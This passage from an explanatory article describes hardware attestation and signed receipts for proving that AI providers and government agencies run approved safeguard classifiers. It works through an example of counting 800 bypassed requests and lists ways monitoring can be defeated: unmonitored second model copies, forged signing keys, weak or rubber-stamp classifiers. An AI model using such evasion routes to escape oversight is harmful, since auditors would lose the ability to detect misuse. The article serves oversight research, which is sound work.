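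PAL*M (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) extended the idea to larger systems that use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. The system can sign statements about how someone modified a model, how it performed on a test, or what it and a user exchanged in a chat session. Such a signed record could have helped in the dispute over whether OpenAI had agreed to build the Pentagon a model with "minimal refusal rates", by showing which model OpenAI started from and which tests the modified version passed, without releasing the model itself.

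*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) is the work most relevant to usage limits. It describes a way for chatbot users to check that the developer ran the advertised safeguard. The safeguard, whose code is public, and the developer's private chatbot both run inside a trusted execution environment, which signs the safeguard's hash together with a hash of the user's message and the reply. When the researchers altered the safeguard, the signature or the reply, the check detected the change every time.

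Even when a signature is valid, outsiders must still take a good deal on trust. In these experiments the language models, including one that served as a safeguard, ran on other companies' servers. The signature therefore showed that the program had called the models, but not what those servers were running. A dishonest developer can also study a public safeguard and learn to fool it. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their method as proof of safety.

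Two other designs cover related gaps. *KNOX* (2026) is meant for AI agents, which can take many steps to complete one instruction. It signs every call to a model and every decision about what the agent may do, and ties the agent's permissions to the original instruction so that nobody can substitute looser ones later. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to let anyone with an ordinary computer confirm that a reply came from the model the provider named, with any hidden instructions the provider had committed to. This would expose a provider that secretly swapped in a cheaper model. But the person checking needs both the request and the reply, which an outsider wouldn't have for classified work. A forbidden request would also pass the check if it went to the right model.

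### What attestation costs

Early prototypes had high overhead, mainly because they could not use GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured the overhead on NVIDIA's H100 GPU, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured it on the newer B200. The table also includes Shiina and colleagues' agent system, which records every piece of user data before releasing it.

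| Work | What it tested | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Attestable Audits* | A small model without a GPU | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), against $2.61 without the protection and $0.12 on a GPU |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | Models on an H100 | 4–8% less text processed per second |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Signed statements about models on an H100 | Under 11% for common operations |
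| Jin and colleagues | A chatbot with a safeguard | 34% slower on average, on a server costing 18.5 times as much per hour |
| Asad and Grunseid | Models on a B200 | 1–3% less text per second if well configured, 30–40% less with standard software |
| Shiina and colleagues | An agent on an H100 that logs data before release | 0.44% longer per task |

The tests differ too much for a strict ranking. The 18.5-fold increase is small in absolute terms, since it compares a server costing 19 cents an hour with one costing a single cent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and may have an interest in a low figure. Even so, a provider that already runs its models on recent GPUs could probably add attestation for a few percent of its computing costs. Deciding what to attest and whom to trust is harder.

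### A receipt for every request

The same methods could produce evidence about a government's use of a model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggested that hardware could issue receipts for a model's work, partly to verify safeguards against, for example, military use.

Suppose an agency runs a provider's model on its own network, and the contract requires an approved classifier to check every request for signs of domestic surveillance. The server that runs the model numbers each request and enters it in an append-only log. The classifier runs in a trusted execution environment and, after checking a request, signs a receipt containing the request's number, a hash of the request and a hash of the classifier. The server adds a secret random value to each request before hashing it, because otherwise somebody could guess a short prompt, hash the guess and look for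 a match.

At the end of the month the agency releases the log and the receipts but none of the prompts. An outsider's software checks the signatures and finds:

- 1,000,000 requests in the log
- 999,200 valid receipts
- 800 requests without one (1,000,000 − 999,200), or 0.08 percent

Without reading any prompts, the outsider has learned that those 800 requests bypassed the classifier, unless a fault destroyed their receipts. The agency would have to explain which happened.

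The server, not the classifier, has to number the requests. If the classifier numbered them, requests that bypassed it would get no number, and the outsider would see 999,200 requests with 999,200 receipts.

Even at a bypass rate of 0.08 percent, the 800 requests involved could be one office's entire surveillance project. Adding a random code for the project to each log entry would help show whether the 800 missing receipts were spread over 300 projects, which would suggest a technical fault, or came from a single project, which would deserve an investigation.

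The provider could go further and make the model refuse any request without a receipt. Shiina and colleagues built a system with a comparable rule, in which no user data can leave until a log entry records the data, the recipient and the reason. In their tests, all 13,402 requests the agent sent to outside tools matched an entry, and the log could accept about 880 entries a second.

A strict rule would stop the model whenever the classifier broke, which is the kind of interruption the Pentagon feared from Anthropic. A military customer might more readily accept a design that lets officers bypass the classifier in an emergency but counts every bypass. If officers bypassed it 800 times, outsiders would see that number and could ask about it.

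### What a perfect count can hide

Even if all 1,000,000 requests had valid receipts, the agency might still be breaking the limit.

Gloria Z thinks attestation could in principle be used to check that a government isn't misusing AI for surveillance, but points out that whoever controls a computer can start another virtual machine on it with no monitoring. That virtual machine could run a second copy of the model. The monitored copy's signed statements would still be true, and its log would show no sign of the other copy.

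Encryption could make this harder. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a provider can install a model on a customer's premises without giving the customer a readable copy. The model arrives encrypted, and the key goes only to software that the provider has approved and the hardware has attested. If the approved software always includes the classifier, the customer can't decrypt the model to run it without the classifier. On an air-gapped network the provider can't hand out keys remotely, so it would have to leave a device on site that releases them under fixed rules. The agency might prefer this too, because a provider that kept control of the keys could disable the model by withholding them, which is the power the Pentagon accused Anthropic of having.

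An outsider could also compare the log with the computing power available. If a site has 100 GPUs and the logged requests would keep only 30 of them busy, somebody should explain what the other 70 are doing. Electricity use and network traffic could help check the explanation. But an agency may have many legitimate uses for spare GPUs, including running other companies' models. Gloria Z lists this kind of accounting among the problems with no settled solution.

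Classifiers also miss violations. Jin and colleagues tested a public safeguard model, Llama Guard 3, which caught 54 percent of the unsafe messages in their sample. If 1,000 of the million requests broke the limit and the agency's classifier caught the same share, it would miss 460 of them, and all 460 would have valid receipts. A provider's own classifier may be far better, but the receipts wouldn't show whether it is. A cleared auditor could estimate the number of misses by reading a random sample of the prompts, as with any log.

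Outsiders also can't tell from a hash whether the rule behind it is good. A classifier that approved every request would still have a hash and could still sign valid receipts. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes that providers commit to the hash of their filtering rules and log every change, while authorised auditors judge whether the rules match the declared policy. This is probably the best use of attestation for secret systems. A cleared auditor could examine the classifier once, and outsiders could then confirm from the hash that the agency was still running the approved version. The auditor would have to repeat the work after every update, and OpenAI says it updates its Pentagon classifiers itself, but outsiders would at least see that an update had happened.

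Receipts don't show what anyone does with the results either. The monitor on Claude Gov could have had a complete set of valid receipts even while Anthropic was unable to read its risk scores.

A classified site might refuse to release even the counts, because a sudden rise in requests could warn an enemy that an operation is coming. The protected software could instead calculate the share of requests with receipts and sign only that figure, 99.92 percent in this example. Officials could withhold the figure, but they couldn't change it without breaking the signature. If they would disclose only whether the share was above 99.9 percent, the answer would be "yes", and outsiders wouldn't learn about the 800 requests without receipts.

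### When the customer holds the machines

All of these designs assume that the chip keeps its signing key secret. According to Gloria Z, the makers of trusted hardware originally focused on defending against software attacks, such as those by a cloud company's administrator. Physical attacks have defeated some of this hardware. Someone who extracted a signing key could produce valid receipts for checks that never took place, and the outsider would still count 1,000,000 out of 1,000,000.

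The risk of physical attack depends heavily on who has the machines. A cloud company that attacked its own servers would lose its customers if anyone found out, and locked cages and cameras deter individual employees. An intelligence agency that wanted to hide a violation would have skilled staff, plenty of time and control over who enters the building. Chantasantitam and colleagues explicitly exclude physical attacks from their analysis, and Shiina and colleagues assume that the hardware protects what is inside it. These assumptions are reasonable for a commercial service, but the papers' security results don't carry over to a server in a military facility.

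The chip makers are another weak point. They create the keys that identify genuine chips, so anyone with access to those keys could forge statements about any software without owning a chip. Gloria Z argues that when a state has strong reasons to cheat, relying only on vendors from one country is probably unacceptable. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so requiring two vendors, as Apple does, would offer less reassurance about the Pentagon than about Apple. Open chip designs, which anyone can examine, might eventually reduce this dependence. A few companies already use them in security chips, but factories and supply chains remain hard to inspect.

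Attestation is therefore more convincing against violations by individuals than by an agency's leaders. An analyst who wants to avoid the classifier, or a contractor who switches it off to save time, probably couldn't extract a key from a chip, but an agency whose leaders have decided to deceive outsiders might be able to.

A cloud company other than the model's maker could reduce the risk by hosting the machines outside the agency, in a data centre approved for secret work. The agency would have no physical access to the chips that sign the receipts. To keep its prompts from the host, it would rely on trusted execution environments, which are designed for this. Outsiders would have to trust the host not to help the agency cheat, even though the agency would be paying it.
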